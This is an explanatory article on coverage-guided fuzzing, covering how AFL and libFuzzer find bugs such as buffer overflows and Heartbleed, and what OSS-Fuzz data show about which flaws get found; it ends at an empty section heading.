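# Coverage-guided fuzzing: which security flaws blind search finds and which it misses

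## What a fuzzer does and what it can notice

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures, most often crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further; otherwise it discards the input. Software companies use fuzzing to find flaws before attackers do, and attackers use it too. According to Serebryany, Moghnie and colleagues, four coverage-guided tools (AFL, libFuzzer, Honggfuzz and syzkaller) have together found tens of thousands of bugs.

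A coverage-guided fuzzer does not understand the program it tests. The flaws it finds and misses depend on a few features of its search, which are easiest to see in an example with one small flaw.

### From a malformed input to a security flaw

Programs read data from untrusted sources, such as web images, network packets and email attachments. The code that reads this data makes assumptions about its form, and an input that breaks an assumption can put the program in a state its author didn't plan for. In C and C++ the result is often a memory error, because these languages let a program write to an address without checking that the address belongs to the intended object.

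The following loop comes from cb, an old Unix utility that tidies the layout of C source code:

```c
while ((cc = getch()) != c) {
    string[j++] = cc;
    ...
}
```

The loop reads characters one at a time and stores them in an array named `string` until it reaches the character held in `c`. It never checks `j`, the position in the array, against the array's size. If the array has room for 200 characters and the input contains 300 before the stopping character, the last 100 overwrite the memory after the array, an error called a buffer overflow. That memory may hold another variable, or the address to which the processor will jump when the current function ends. Whoever chooses the input can overwrite that address and, in the worst case, choose which instructions the machine runs. One of the main ways the Internet worm of 1988 got into machines was by causing such an overflow through `gets()`,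 a standard C routine that reads text with no way to limit its length.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) found the cb loop, among other failures, in the study that gave fuzzing its name, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had been working over a dial-up line on a stormy night when rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed ordinary Unix programs. The three then wrote a small program at the University of Wisconsin, called fuzz, to produce random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix. Between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version, including the two most popular screen editors, vi and emacs. IBM's AIX did about as badly as the other versions, although it had gone through commercial product testing. The study was published in 1990.

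One of the crashes came from the randomly generated string `!o%8f`, entered at the command shell csh. The shell found no earlier command that matched, put the text into an error message, and passed the message to a printing routine that treats a per cent sign as an instruction to format a number. The researchers used this understanding of the crash to write `!o%888888888f` by hand, which makes most versions of csh print a seemingly endless run of spaces.

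Miller and colleagues counted a program as failing only if it crashed or looped forever, and did not check whether its output was right. This coarse test turned out to be a large part of the method's appeal. Wheeler (2014) explains in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that in ordinary testing somebody has to work out the expected output for every input, which takes a lot of work when there are many tests. Fuzzing checks only for plainly bad behavior, so it can use enormous numbers of inputs.

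### Black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzers

Miller's generator is a black-box fuzzer, which means it has access only to the program's inputs and outputs. Such a tool runs fast, but even an enormous number of inputs is a tiny fraction of those possible. Wheeler calculates that a program that only adds two 64-bit integers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and that trying them all, at five processor cycles each on a 4 GHz machine, would take about 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

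A white-box fuzzer works from the program's internals. In practice this mostly means symbolic execution, in which a tool runs the program on unknowns instead of specific values and solves equations to find an input that takes a chosen path. Producing each input this way takes far more computation. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a survey by Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), places grey-box fuzzers between black-box and white-box ones. Grey-box fuzzers gather partial information from each run, usually about which code ran, trading precision for speed. Coverage-guided fuzzers are grey-box fuzzers that rely on instructions the compiler adds to the program to record each jump from one straight-line block of code to another. Each such jump is called an edge, and AFL measures coverage in edges.

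A toy example in the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, gives an idea of how much this little information buys. The test program crashes if its input begins with the characters HI!, which it checks one after another. A random input begins with those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. But an input that begins with H gets one check further than the rest, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it, and before long has one that begins with HI. In the documented run, which started with no sample inputs at all, the last log entry before the crash belongs to input number 1,832. (By default libFuzzer also looks at the values on either side of a comparison, which may have sped this up.)

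### Harness, seeds, oracle and sanitizer

A fuzzer produces bytes, but a software library's functions expect arguments of particular types in a particular order. A small program called a harness turns the bytes into arguments, calls the library, handles errors and frees the memory afterwards. The fuzzer runs the harness repeatedly. A program that simply opens a file may need no harness.

The fuzzer works by altering inputs called seeds, which are normally well-formed. Its collection of seeds, the corpus, grows as the search goes on. For a graphics library, LLVM suggests starting with a variety of small PNG, JPEG and GIF files. LibFuzzer works without seeds, but less efficiently if the format is complex. A valid image already has the right headers in the right places, so the fuzzer starts with structure that it would otherwise have to find by chance.

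The last component is the oracle, which detects when a run has gone wrong. The simplest oracle relies on the operating system, which stops a program that tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. By default, libFuzzer also counts a run as a failure if it takes longer than 20 minutes or uses more than two gigabytes of memory.

An oracle of this sort misses many memory errors. Manès and colleagues describe an overflow that replaces a pointer with another valid address. The program may run to the end and return a wrong result, and the fuzzer records an ordinary run. A sanitizer exposes such errors by having the compiler add checks that stop the program when the error occurs. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes their tool of the same name. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, the tool keeps one "shadow" byte, which records how many of the eight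 the program may use. It puts forbidden strips, or redzones, around arrays and other objects, and it keeps freed memory off limits for a while. Before a read or write, the added code looks up the shadow byte and halts the program if the address is forbidden. In the cb loop, the first character past the end of `string` would land in a redzone and end the run.

The checks slow a program by 73 per cent on average and raise its memory use 3.4 times, which is acceptable for fuzzing. The tool had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser by the time its developers described it. It still misses some bugs, such as a write to position 500 of a 100-byte array, which can land past the redzone in a neighbouring array that the shadow bytes mark as valid memory.

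Heartbleed shows how much a fuzzer's results can depend on its oracle. This flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of web traffic, was present in released versions from March 2012 until its disclosure in April 2014. A client could send a short "heartbeat" message that overstated its own length, and the server would reply with as many bytes as the message claimed to contain, reading past its end into other data in memory. Wheeler says ordinary fuzzers missed the flaw because reading past the end of a buffer usually doesn't crash a program, whereas writing past the end often does.

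A year after Heartbleed was disclosed, Hanno Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. The first crash came after about six hours, and the sanitizer's report named the heartbeat function. AFL could supply input only as files at the time, so Böck wrote a harness in which two copies of OpenSSL exchange messages, one of which is read from a file. His seed was the first message of a normal connection. The experiment is not a clean test of what fuzzing would have done in 2012, because Böck knew there was a bug and pointed the fuzzer at the opening exchange of a connection, where it could be found, though he tried not to use what he knew about it. He also grants that in early 2014 AFL was barely known and hard to combine with AddressSanitizer.

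### Reach, trigger, notice

To find a bug, a fuzzer needs an input that reaches the faulty code, meaning the program runs that code, and triggers the fault, meaning the program enters a state in which the code goes wrong. The oracle must then detect the fault. Any heartbeat message reaches the Heartbleed code, but only one with an overstated length triggers the over-read, and detecting it takes a tool like AddressSanitizer.

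*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures these conditions separately. The researchers took bugs that developers had fixed in widely used open-source software and put them back into recent versions of the code. Beside each bug they placed a probe that records when the program reaches the faulty code and when its variables take the values that trigger the bug. They then ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on nine pieces of software that contained 127 bugs in all. The fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43, so 50 were never reached and 34 were reached but never triggered. AFL++, the successor to AFL, triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

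These figures probably understate what fuzzing can do, since 24 hours is a short campaign and the benchmark's original paper, *Magma* (2020), found that longer runs trigger more bugs. That paper also had a triggering input for only 45 per cent of its 118 bugs. Nobody had yet shown that the others could be triggered in the newer code, so a fuzzer's failure to trigger them is weak evidence against it.

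Coverage measures only the first of the three conditions. An input that runs the faulty code with harmless values counts the same as one whose values almost trigger the flaw, if both take the same edges. Wheeler makes a related point about Heartbleed, which was caused by a missing length check. A coverage tool can show that an existing line has never run, but not that a line is missing, so a test suite that ran every statement and branch in OpenSSL could still have missed the bug.

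Hazimeh and colleagues observe that sanitizers suit most security-critical bugs, which show up as violations of low-level rules. A bug that exhausts memory or time often shows up as a timeout, long after the fault occurs. In a semantic bug, the program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, and an oracle can detect this only if it has a specification or a reference to compare against.

### In what sense the search is blind

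Manès and colleagues class most coverage-guided fuzzers as evolutionary algorithms. The corpus is the population, random alteration supplies the variation, and new coverage measures fitness. Nothing in this loop represents what a heartbeat message is for or how long an array is. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, explains that AFL++ in its usual form has no information about what properly formed input looks like. The search is guided by new coverage rather than by bugs, and the fuzzer saves any inputs that happen to cause crashes.

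The tool still contains some human judgment. AFL++ sometimes overwrites part of the input with values such as −1, 127 or 32,767, which its developers chose because they suspected that such numbers trigger bugs. People supply the rest of the knowledge through the harness, the seeds and the oracle, and they can get these wrong. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 586 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and found 53 defects, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Repairing the harnesses exposed two library bugs that the defects had hidden, including an over-read in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old.

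Language models have begun to take over harness writing. Sheng and colleagues built a model-based agent whose harnesses matched the coverage of 100 human-written ones to within two percentage points. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) reports another generator, whose harnesses covered 1.7 to 4.3 times as many branches as those from three earlier automatic tools on 25 open-source projects. Better harnesses let a fuzzer reach more code, but they don't define what should count as a failure. AddressSanitizer works for almost any C program because no C program should access memory outside its own objects. Rules about whether one user may read another's files vary by program, so a fuzzer can detect a violation only if its oracle includes that program's rule.

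## How AFL grew a JPEG image from the word "hello"

In November 2014 Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL while working at Google, ran it on a program that reads JPEG images. His only seed was a text file containing the word "hello". He described the search step by step in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014).

The program, djpeg, rejected the seed because it started with the bytes 0x68 0x65, the hexadecimal codes for "h" and "e". A JPEG has to start with 0xff 0xd8, which Lane (1992) calls the SOI (start of image) marker in *jrdjfif.c*, a source file from the same group's JPEG software.

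Almost at once, AFL tried an input whose first byte was 0xff. Because djpeg checks the first two bytes one at a time, the correct first byte took it to the second check, along an edge that no earlier run had taken. AFL therefore saved the input, even though djpeg still reported that the file wasn't a JPEG. AFL altered the input further and soon had a file that began with 0xff 0xd8, and djpeg now reported that the file ended too early and contained no image.

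The error messages that followed are a rough record of the search. In one saved file, djpeg found two start markers. Roughly a thousand saved files later, it parsed another far enough to report a missing quantization table, the numbers that control how coarsely a JPEG stores detail. After about six hours on eight processor cores, and several hundred million runs, AFL produced a valid image, a blank grey one 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL then used it as a seed and quickly made more varied pictures.

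Zalewski had done nothing to prepare AFL for JPEG, and he was surprised that the experiment worked. A fuzzer without feedback would have had essentially no chance, because it would have had to get dozens of random changes right in the same input.

### Recording the edges

AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which Zalewski wrote for the original AFL, gives the instructions that the compiler adds at every branch point as three lines of C. With shorter names they amount to this:

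```c
here = 51966;             // random number, fixed at compile time
map[here ^ previous]++;   // count this jump
previous = here >> 1;     // remember where we were
```

Each block of code has its own random number. When the program enters a block, it combines that number with the one stored from the previous block using exclusive or (XOR, written `^`), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The result is a position in an array called the map, and the program adds one to the byte there. It then shifts the block's number one bit to the right and stores it for the next jump.

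AFL needs the shift because XOR gives the same result in either order. Suppose block A is numbered 1100 in binary and block B is numbered 1010. Their XOR is 0110 whichever comes first, so without the shift AFL would record jumps from A to B and from B to A at the same position. With the shift, A to B gives 0110 ^ 1010 = 1100, and B to A gives 0101 ^ 1100 = 1001. The shift also separates tight loops, in which a block jumps back to itself. Any number XORed with itself is zero, so without the shift all such loops would share position zero.

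The map has 65,536 bytes. Two edges sometimes land on the same byte, and AFL counts them as one. Zalewski puts the share of colliding edges at 1.5 per cent for a program with 2,000 branch points, 7 per cent for 10,000 and 30 per cent for 50,000. Most of his targets had between 2,000 and 10,000. A bigger map would have fewer collisions, but this one fits in the processor's cache, and AFL can check it in microseconds. Zalewski no longer updates AFL and points readers to AFL++. According to its *Changelog*, AFL++ has supported up to four billion edges since version 4.20c.

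AFL records edges, the jumps from one block of code to the next, although recording only which blocks ran would be simpler. A program that runs blocks A, B, C, D, E and one that runs A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks in a different order, and only a record of edges tells them apart. The difference matters, according to Zalewski, because security flaws come more often from an unexpected jump between blocks than from merely reaching a new block.

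### Deciding what to keep

After each run, AFL compares the map with its record of all earlier runs. If the program took a new edge, AFL adds the input to the queue, its name for the corpus. AFL also sorts the number of times the program took each edge into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If an input moves a known edge into a new bucket, AFL adds that input to the queue too. It saves inputs that cause crashes or hangs separately and discards the rest. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes the same buckets and rule in AFL++.

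These buckets let AFL notice when a block runs twice instead of once and ignore a loop that goes from 47 rounds to 48. The drawback is that AFL can also miss a difference that matters. If the array in the previous section's cb loop holds 200 characters, copying 130 is harmless and copying 201 causes an overflow, but both counts fall into the top bucket. AFL may still find the longer input by chance, but its feedback doesn't guide it there.

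The rule also ignores the overall path a run takes. Suppose AFL has already seen the runs A, B, C, D, E and A, B, C, A, E. A new run goes round the loop A, B, C three times and then on to D and E. It takes no new edges, so AFL would discard its input if it considered only edges. AFL keeps the input only because the run takes the jump from A to B three times, which is a new count. A program with loops has a practically unlimited number of distinct paths, and a fuzzer that kept an input for each would soon have too many to work through.

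AFL adds new finds to its queue without automatically replacing the old ones, so it can explore features of a format that can't occur together in one file. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and evolved it towards the highest coverage, but in Zalewski's tests this was not substantially better than blind fuzzing. For most programs, AFL's queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files. About 10 to 30 per cent were added because they reached a new edge, and the rest because they changed the number of times an edge ran.

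In the JPEG run, AFL made the first valid image by joining two saved files, numbers 1,005 and 1,270. AFL adds the tag `+cov` to the name of a file that reaches a new edge. File 1,005 doesn't have that tag, so AFL saved it only because the count for a known edge had changed.

### How AFL alters a file

AFL's file names also record how it made each file. The input with the correct first byte is named `id:000001,src:000000,op:int8,pos:0,val:-1,+cov`, meaning that AFL took file 0 and wrote the value −1 at position 0. A computer stores −1 in a single byte as 0xff. *american fuzzy lop*, the tool's source code (Zalewski, 2016), includes −1 in a short list of bug-prone "interesting" values that AFL writes over each position in turn. AFL therefore found the first byte of a JPEG by working through a fixed list that happened to contain it.

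Writing in such values is one of several stages that AFL applies to a new seed in a fixed order before making any random changes. In *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), Zalewski measured how much work each stage took and how many new paths it found. The yields were similar across image and archive formats, and each figure counts only the paths that earlier stages could not have found.

| Stage | Change to the file | Runs per byte of the file | New paths per million runs |
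|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | Inverts one, two or four adjacent bits | 8 for each width | About 70, 20 and 10 |
| Byte flips | Inverts one, two or four adjacent bytes | About 1 for each width | About 30 |
| Arithmetic | Adds or subtracts up to 35 | About 20 | 2 to 8 |
| Known integers | Writes in about two dozen values, such as −1 and 1,024 | About 30 | 2 to 5 |

On these figures, the fixed stages need fewer than 500 runs for a file as short as "hello", which explains why the first step came so fast. The second byte was harder to find because the letter e (101) is too far from 0xd8 (216) for the arithmetic stage, and 0xd8 is not on the list of interesting values. AFL found it in the random stage, which Zalewski calls havoc.

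In the havoc stage, AFL applies a number of random changes to one copy of the file. It may flip bits, set a byte to a random value, add a small number, or delete, copy or overwrite a whole block. AFL produced the file with the correct second byte by making 16 such changes at once. Zalewski found that this stage usually finds at least as many new paths as all the fixed stages together. A sample status display in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* shows 1,903 finds from havoc and fewer than 200 from the fixed stages.

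If havoc stops finding anything new, AFL tries splicing. It cuts two saved files at a random point, joins the front of one to the back of the other, and puts the result through a short round of havoc. In Zalewski's measurements, splicing increased the number of paths found by about 20 per cent. In the JPEG run, it produced both file 1,005 and the valid image that AFL made from that file, presumably because each half contained a structure that the other lacked.

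Later work changed both parts of this scheme. Experiments showed that fuzzers covered more code without the fixed stages, and most developers switched them off by default. As the table shows, the first JPEG was 7,069 bytes long, so a full pass over it would take more than half a million runs. *MendelFuzz* (Zheng et al., 2025) found that most of this effort was wasted, because 0.5 per cent of the bytes in a seed accounted for 84 per cent of the inputs that increased coverage. It introduced a version of the fixed stages that finds those bytes and skips most of the others, and AFL++ now uses it by default. AFL++ turned splicing off by default in version 4.31c because research had shown it to be counterproductive, and now uses it only when two passes through the queue find nothing.

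### Spending the runs well

Since AFL makes its changes blindly, it depends on running the program very often. Several hundred million runs in six hours is about ten thousand a second or more across the eight cores. Starting the program from scratch each time would be much slower, so AFL starts it once, stops it just before it does any real work, and makes a fresh copy of the stopped program for each input. This makes fuzzing 1.5 to 2 times as fast for fast programs. AFL also abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal, even if the input might have reached new code, on the assumption that it will find a faster input that reaches the same code.

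Long files slow the search too, because the program takes longer to read them and a random change is less likely to hit a byte that matters. AFL trims each file before working on it. It removes a block of data, runs the program again, and keeps the shorter file if the map does not change. This typically shortens a file by 5 to 20 per cent.

Later finds also make many files in the queue redundant. From time to time, AFL picks a smaller set of favored files that still covers every edge seen so far. It goes through the edges one by one, and if no file chosen so far covers an edge, it adds the file that covers it with the best combination of short running time and small size. The favored set is usually five to ten times smaller than the whole queue. AFL keeps the other files but skips 99 per cent of them while new favored files are waiting. When none are waiting, it skips 75 per cent of the non-favored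 files it has never fuzzed and 95 per cent of those it has.

Even so, a thorough search takes a long time. *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends fuzzing most programs for days or weeks. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which used AFL++ 5.01a, several campaigns were still finding new paths after running for days.

### How much the feedback adds

Fuzzers used coverage before AFL. According to AFL's documentation, Tavis Ormandy pioneered a method that used coverage to pick a good subset of seeds from a huge collection of files, then fuzzed those seeds in the ordinary way, without feedback. AFL uses coverage throughout the search, and Zalewski tested how much each part of its coverage signal contributes.

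He tested GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes, called a diff, to a file. He started from a dummy text file and ran the fuzzer with progressively richer feedback. Of the two blind runs, the short one was a single round of testing, and the long one ran for about as many cycles as the guided runs took.

| Feedback | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input the fuzzer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
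| None (the seed itself) | 156 | 163 | – |
| Blind, short run | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of one type of diff (RCS) |
| Blind, long run | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of another type (context) |
| Block coverage | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| Edge coverage | 1,452 | 2,070 | Context diff with one change |
| Edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | Context diff with four changes |

The long blind run added 102 edges to those the seed already reached, and AFL added 2,434. Even block coverage, the crudest signal, was enough to get the fuzzer from a four-byte fragment to an almost valid file. Tracking edges instead raised the total by 83 per cent, and adding hit counts raised it by another quarter. The comparison covers only one program and gives a single figure for each method, though random search varies from run to run. Chance is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between AFL and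 blind fuzzing, but it could more easily explain part of the gap between the two best methods. Zalewski left switches for the weaker modes in the source code, so anyone can repeat the comparison on another program.

He also ran a version with a valid diff as the seed and only the fixed stages. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and AFL 2,040, a much smaller difference. The seed alone covered 717 edges, so the fuzzer had less structure to discover, although the lack of random changes may also have limited AFL's coverage. AFL found one crash in this test and the other methods found none, which is too few to compare how well they find bugs.

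### Why one step at a time is so much cheaper

When a program checks its input one byte at a time, as in libFuzzer's HI! example, a fuzzer that guesses at random needs 256 tries on average for each required byte, or 512 for two. If the program compares both bytes in one operation, an input with one correct byte takes the same edges as an input with none, so the fuzzer doesn't save it. The fuzzer then has to guess both bytes at once, which takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 tries on average.

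So the cost adds up in one case and multiplies in the other. The gap soon becomes enormous, even at a billion runs a day:

| Length of the required value | Tries, one byte at a time | Tries, all at once | Time for all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 512 | 65,536 | About 6 seconds |
| 4 bytes | 1,024 | 4.3 billion | About 4 days |
| 8 bytes | 2,048 | 2<sup>64</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | About 50 million years |

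At the same speed, eight separate one-byte checks would take less than a fifth of a second.

These figures assume that the fuzzer changes only the bytes in question, that every value is equally likely, and that each correct byte leads to a new edge. They also assume that the fuzzer switches to an improved input immediately and works on no other file. A real fuzzer spends most of its tries on other bytes and other files, and often changes a byte that was already correct. But its list of interesting values sometimes helps, as it did with 0xff.

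Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, analyze a slightly more realistic case, a program that checks its input one character at a time and crashes on the word "bad!". The fuzzer picks one of the four characters at random and gives it a random value. Each try therefore has a 1/4 × 1/256 chance, or one in 1,024, of getting the next character right. Getting all four right takes about 4,100 tries if the fuzzer builds on each improved input as soon as it finds one.

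AFL moves on more slowly than that because it makes a roughly fixed number of inputs from each seed before turning to the next. If that number is 65,536, finding "bad!" takes about 262,000 tries. This is 64 times the ideal figure, but guessing random four-character strings would take about 4.3 billion tries.

Much of the waste comes from inputs that follow paths the fuzzer has already seen. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. A tenth of the paths it found had each received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, while 30 per cent had received just one. The paths with the most inputs were often those that reject invalid files. Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, tries only a few variations of a new seed at first and exponentially more each time it returns to that seed. It tries fewer variations of seeds whose paths already receive many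 inputs. In 24-hour runs it exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL didn't find. AFLFast makes the same kinds of changes to inputs as AFL, so it is faster at passing checks that can be solved in small steps but no better at those that must be solved all at once.

### The password and the CDATA section

Zalewski gave an example of such a check in his JPEG post:

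```c
if (strcmp(header.magic_password, "h4ck3d by p1gZ")) goto terminate_now;
```

The routine `strcmp`, which checks whether two strings match, is normally in a system library that AFL doesn't instrument. A password with 13 of its 14 characters right therefore triggers the same edge as one with none right, and AFL discards both. Zalewski concluded that AFL would be less successful at generating PNG images or web pages than JPEGs. A PNG file begins with a fixed eight-byte signature, so AFL faces the 50-million-year problem in the table if a decoder compares the whole signature at once. The usual solution is to supply a real PNG as a seed.

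Later that month Zalewski published a result that seemed to contradict what he had said, in *afl-fuzz: nobody expects CDATA sections in XML*. He had already seen AFL produce ELF files, the standard format for Linux programs, which start with a fixed four-byte value. AFL could have found that value by luck, since it can run a fast program billions of times a day. He then tried xmllint, a tool that checks XML documents, with the seed `<a b="c">d</a>`. After two days on one machine, AFL had saved a file containing a CDATA section, which the parser treats as plain text. These sections start with the nine characters `<![CDATA[`, and nine bytes have 2<sup>72</sup> possible values, far too many to guess.

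The saved files showed that AFL had found `<![CDATA[` in steps. One contained `<![`, and later ones got as far as `<![C`, `<![CD`, `<![CDA` and `<![CDAT`. Each extra character had evidently led to a new edge, and Zalewski offered two explanations for how the nine-byte check had become nine one-byte checks. AFL told the compiler to optimize heavily, which may make it replace a call to `strcmp` on a short fixed string with a separate test and jump for each character. libxml2, the library behind xmllint, also made some of its comparisons one character at a time, probably to speed up the parser.

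Whether AFL can get past a comparison thus depends partly on how the compiler translates it, so the same line of source code may stop AFL in one build but not in another. Zalewski warned that AFL would still be unable to get past plenty of similar syntax. Other developers soon made the compiler split comparisons on purpose, as in laf-intel, an AFL extension that *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) describes.

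## OSS-Fuzz: what continuous fuzzing has found and left behind

Most volunteer projects can't manage to run a fuzzer for days or weeks, and again whenever the code changes. OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, does this for open-source software for free. Its bug reports eventually become public, so researchers can study what coverage-guided fuzzing finds in everyday use and how quickly.

### From enrolment to bug report

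To join OSS-Fuzz, a project must have a public code repository. As Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, the project's developers write the harnesses themselves and upload instructions for building the software. OSS-Fuzz then fetches the current code, normally at least once a day, and compiles it together with the harnesses. ClusterFuzz, the system that spreads the work over many machines, downloads the compiled programs and the corpus and starts fuzzing. It uses libFuzzer by default, and more than 99 per cent of projects use that fuzzer, alone or alongside others.

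When an input causes a failure, ClusterFuzz automatically files a report. The report gives the type of crash, an automatic severity rating and the range of code changes in which the bug first appeared. It stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug, which gives them a head start on attackers. Another tool, Fuzz Introspector, publishes a daily report of how much of the code the fuzzer ran.

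OSS-Fuzz was fuzzing 1,311 projects in September 2025. Shirai and colleagues put its total at more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities found and fixed. The public record is consistent with the bug total. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues collected 72,660 reports from the service's issue tracker for an earlier study, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), and developers had marked 56,173 of them as fixed.

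### Which bugs dominate

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021), one of the first large studies of these reports, covered 23,907 bugs in 316 projects. About 52 per cent of the bugs mainly threatened availability, meaning they made the software crash, hang or run out of memory. About 13 per cent did not recur reliably when developers reran the input, and developers were less likely to fix those.

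The mix of bug types depends heavily on the programming language. To compare languages, Shirai and colleagues took the reports that developers had resolved or closed by June 2025. They kept only projects with at least ten bugs, reasoning that a project with almost none after a long period of fuzzing probably has a faulty setup. They sorted the remaining 61,444 bugs, from 559 projects, by the top-level categories of CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

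| Language | Projects | Bugs | Most common category | Median days to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78 | 5,364 | Resource management (48.6%) | 7.0 |
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | Resource management (50.7%) | 9.5 |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | None clearly dominant | Not measured |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | Control flow (50.2%) | 2.8 |
| Python | 41 | 769 | Control flow (79.0%) | 26.8 |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | Control flow (47.0%) | 3.9 |

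The resource management category includes buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory, so it is too broad to show how many of the C and C++ bugs would let an attacker corrupt memory. The control flow category includes failures of assertions, which are checks that developers write into their code, and functions that call themselves until they run out of stack space. Java and Python manage memory for the programmer, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse it, so in those languages fuzzing mostly finds bugs that make a program stop itself.

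OSS-Fuzz labels about 23 per cent of all the bugs as vulnerabilities. The share is under 10 per cent in Rust and 46 per cent in Java, although almost all the Java vulnerabilities are rated medium severity. Software assigns those ratings, so the pattern may reflect the rating rules as well as Java itself. All these figures include only bugs that the oracle can detect, so they leave out, for example, bugs that make a Python library silently return wrong answers.

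### How soon they appear

OSS-Fuzz finds bugs fastest just after a project enrols. In their 2025 study, Shirai and colleagues examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage measurements, or roughly a year in the service. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of the projects, and the second in 20 per cent. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5 per cent, and it then stayed around a median of 2.19 per cent for more than two thousand sessions.

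The researchers counted sessions from build logs, so the figures don't measure how much computing time each project received. Even so, the curve shows that early sessions find flaws that had built up before anyone fuzzed the project, while later sessions find flaws at a low but steady rate. At one session a day, 2.19 per cent comes to about eight bug-finding sessions per project per year.

Many of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds come from new code. In an earlier study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, Zhu and colleagues found that recent code changes had introduced 77 per cent of them, and that this share was higher in projects that had been fuzzed for a long time. Coverage figures also suggest that code changes matter. Coverage had risen in 52 per cent of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28 per cent, while it had stayed exactly the same in 61 per cent of the sessions that found nothing.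 Lower coverage is very unlikely to help a fuzzer find bugs, so Shirai and colleagues attribute the bugs found when coverage fell to large code changes, which add both untested lines and new mistakes.

Estimates of how long a bug exists before OSS-Fuzz finds it vary widely. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection and another 5.3 days to a fix. Keller and colleagues studied 44,102 reports and the code changes behind them, and found that the median bug had existed for 324 days, though developers fixed it within 2 days of detection. The studies probably measured different things. Ding and Le Goues relied on OSS-Fuzz's record of the build in which a crash first appeared, which cannot go back further than the service's builds of the project. A bug that was already three years old when the project enrolled can therefore look new or be left out of the count. The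 detection times in the table come from the same record and have the same weakness.

Even in new code, the fuzzers run only a modest share of the lines. Shirai and colleagues measured the share of recently changed lines that fuzzers ran in 312 projects. The median was about 30 per cent for Go and 23 per cent for Python, and below 10 per cent for C, C++, Java and Rust. Python's coverage of changed code is relatively high, yet its bugs take the longest to detect, and nobody has yet explained why.

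Staying enrolled doesn't reliably improve a project's coverage either. The 2025 study found that median coverage across all projects rose almost without interruption as sessions accumulated, with a rank correlation of 0.962, where 1 would be a perfectly steady rise. But within individual projects, the median correlation was 0.006, which is effectively no trend. The overall rise may partly reflect which projects are in the sample, because only the longest-enrolled ones have had two thousand sessions. In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage fell almost continuously over 2,247 reports because the fuzzer kept running about the same number of lines while the developers added more.

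### Why each new bug costs more

Fuzzing a program that doesn't change finds fewer new bugs over time. Böhme and Falk measured this decline in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), using more than four years of processor time on almost three hundred open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding a fixed number of additional bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, and finding the next batch of that size required multiplying it again.

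Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose one machine makes a billion runs a day. The easiest remaining bug turns up once in a billion runs, the next once in two billion, and each one after that half as often as the one before. One machine finds the first bug in about a day. Finding the second in a day takes two machines, the third takes four, and the eleventh takes 1,024. Those 1,024 machines would find the first bug again in under a minute and a half. Adding machines therefore makes known bugs very quick to rediscover, but each new bug takes about as many runs as all the earlier ones together. Real bugs don't follow such a regular pattern, but the computing needed grows in this way whenever the remaining bugs get rarer by a roughly constant factor.

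Coverage behaves similarly. According to a summary by Shirai and colleagues, Liyanage and colleagues fuzzed programs for seven days and found that coverage grew with the logarithm of time, with no sign of approaching a ceiling. This means that extending a run from one hour to ten reaches as much new code as extending it from ten hours to a hundred.

This partly helps defenders. In the example above, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on ten times as many machines finds only about three bugs that the defender has missed. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker uses a better harness or a method that finds the remaining bugs more easily.

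### Estimating what is left

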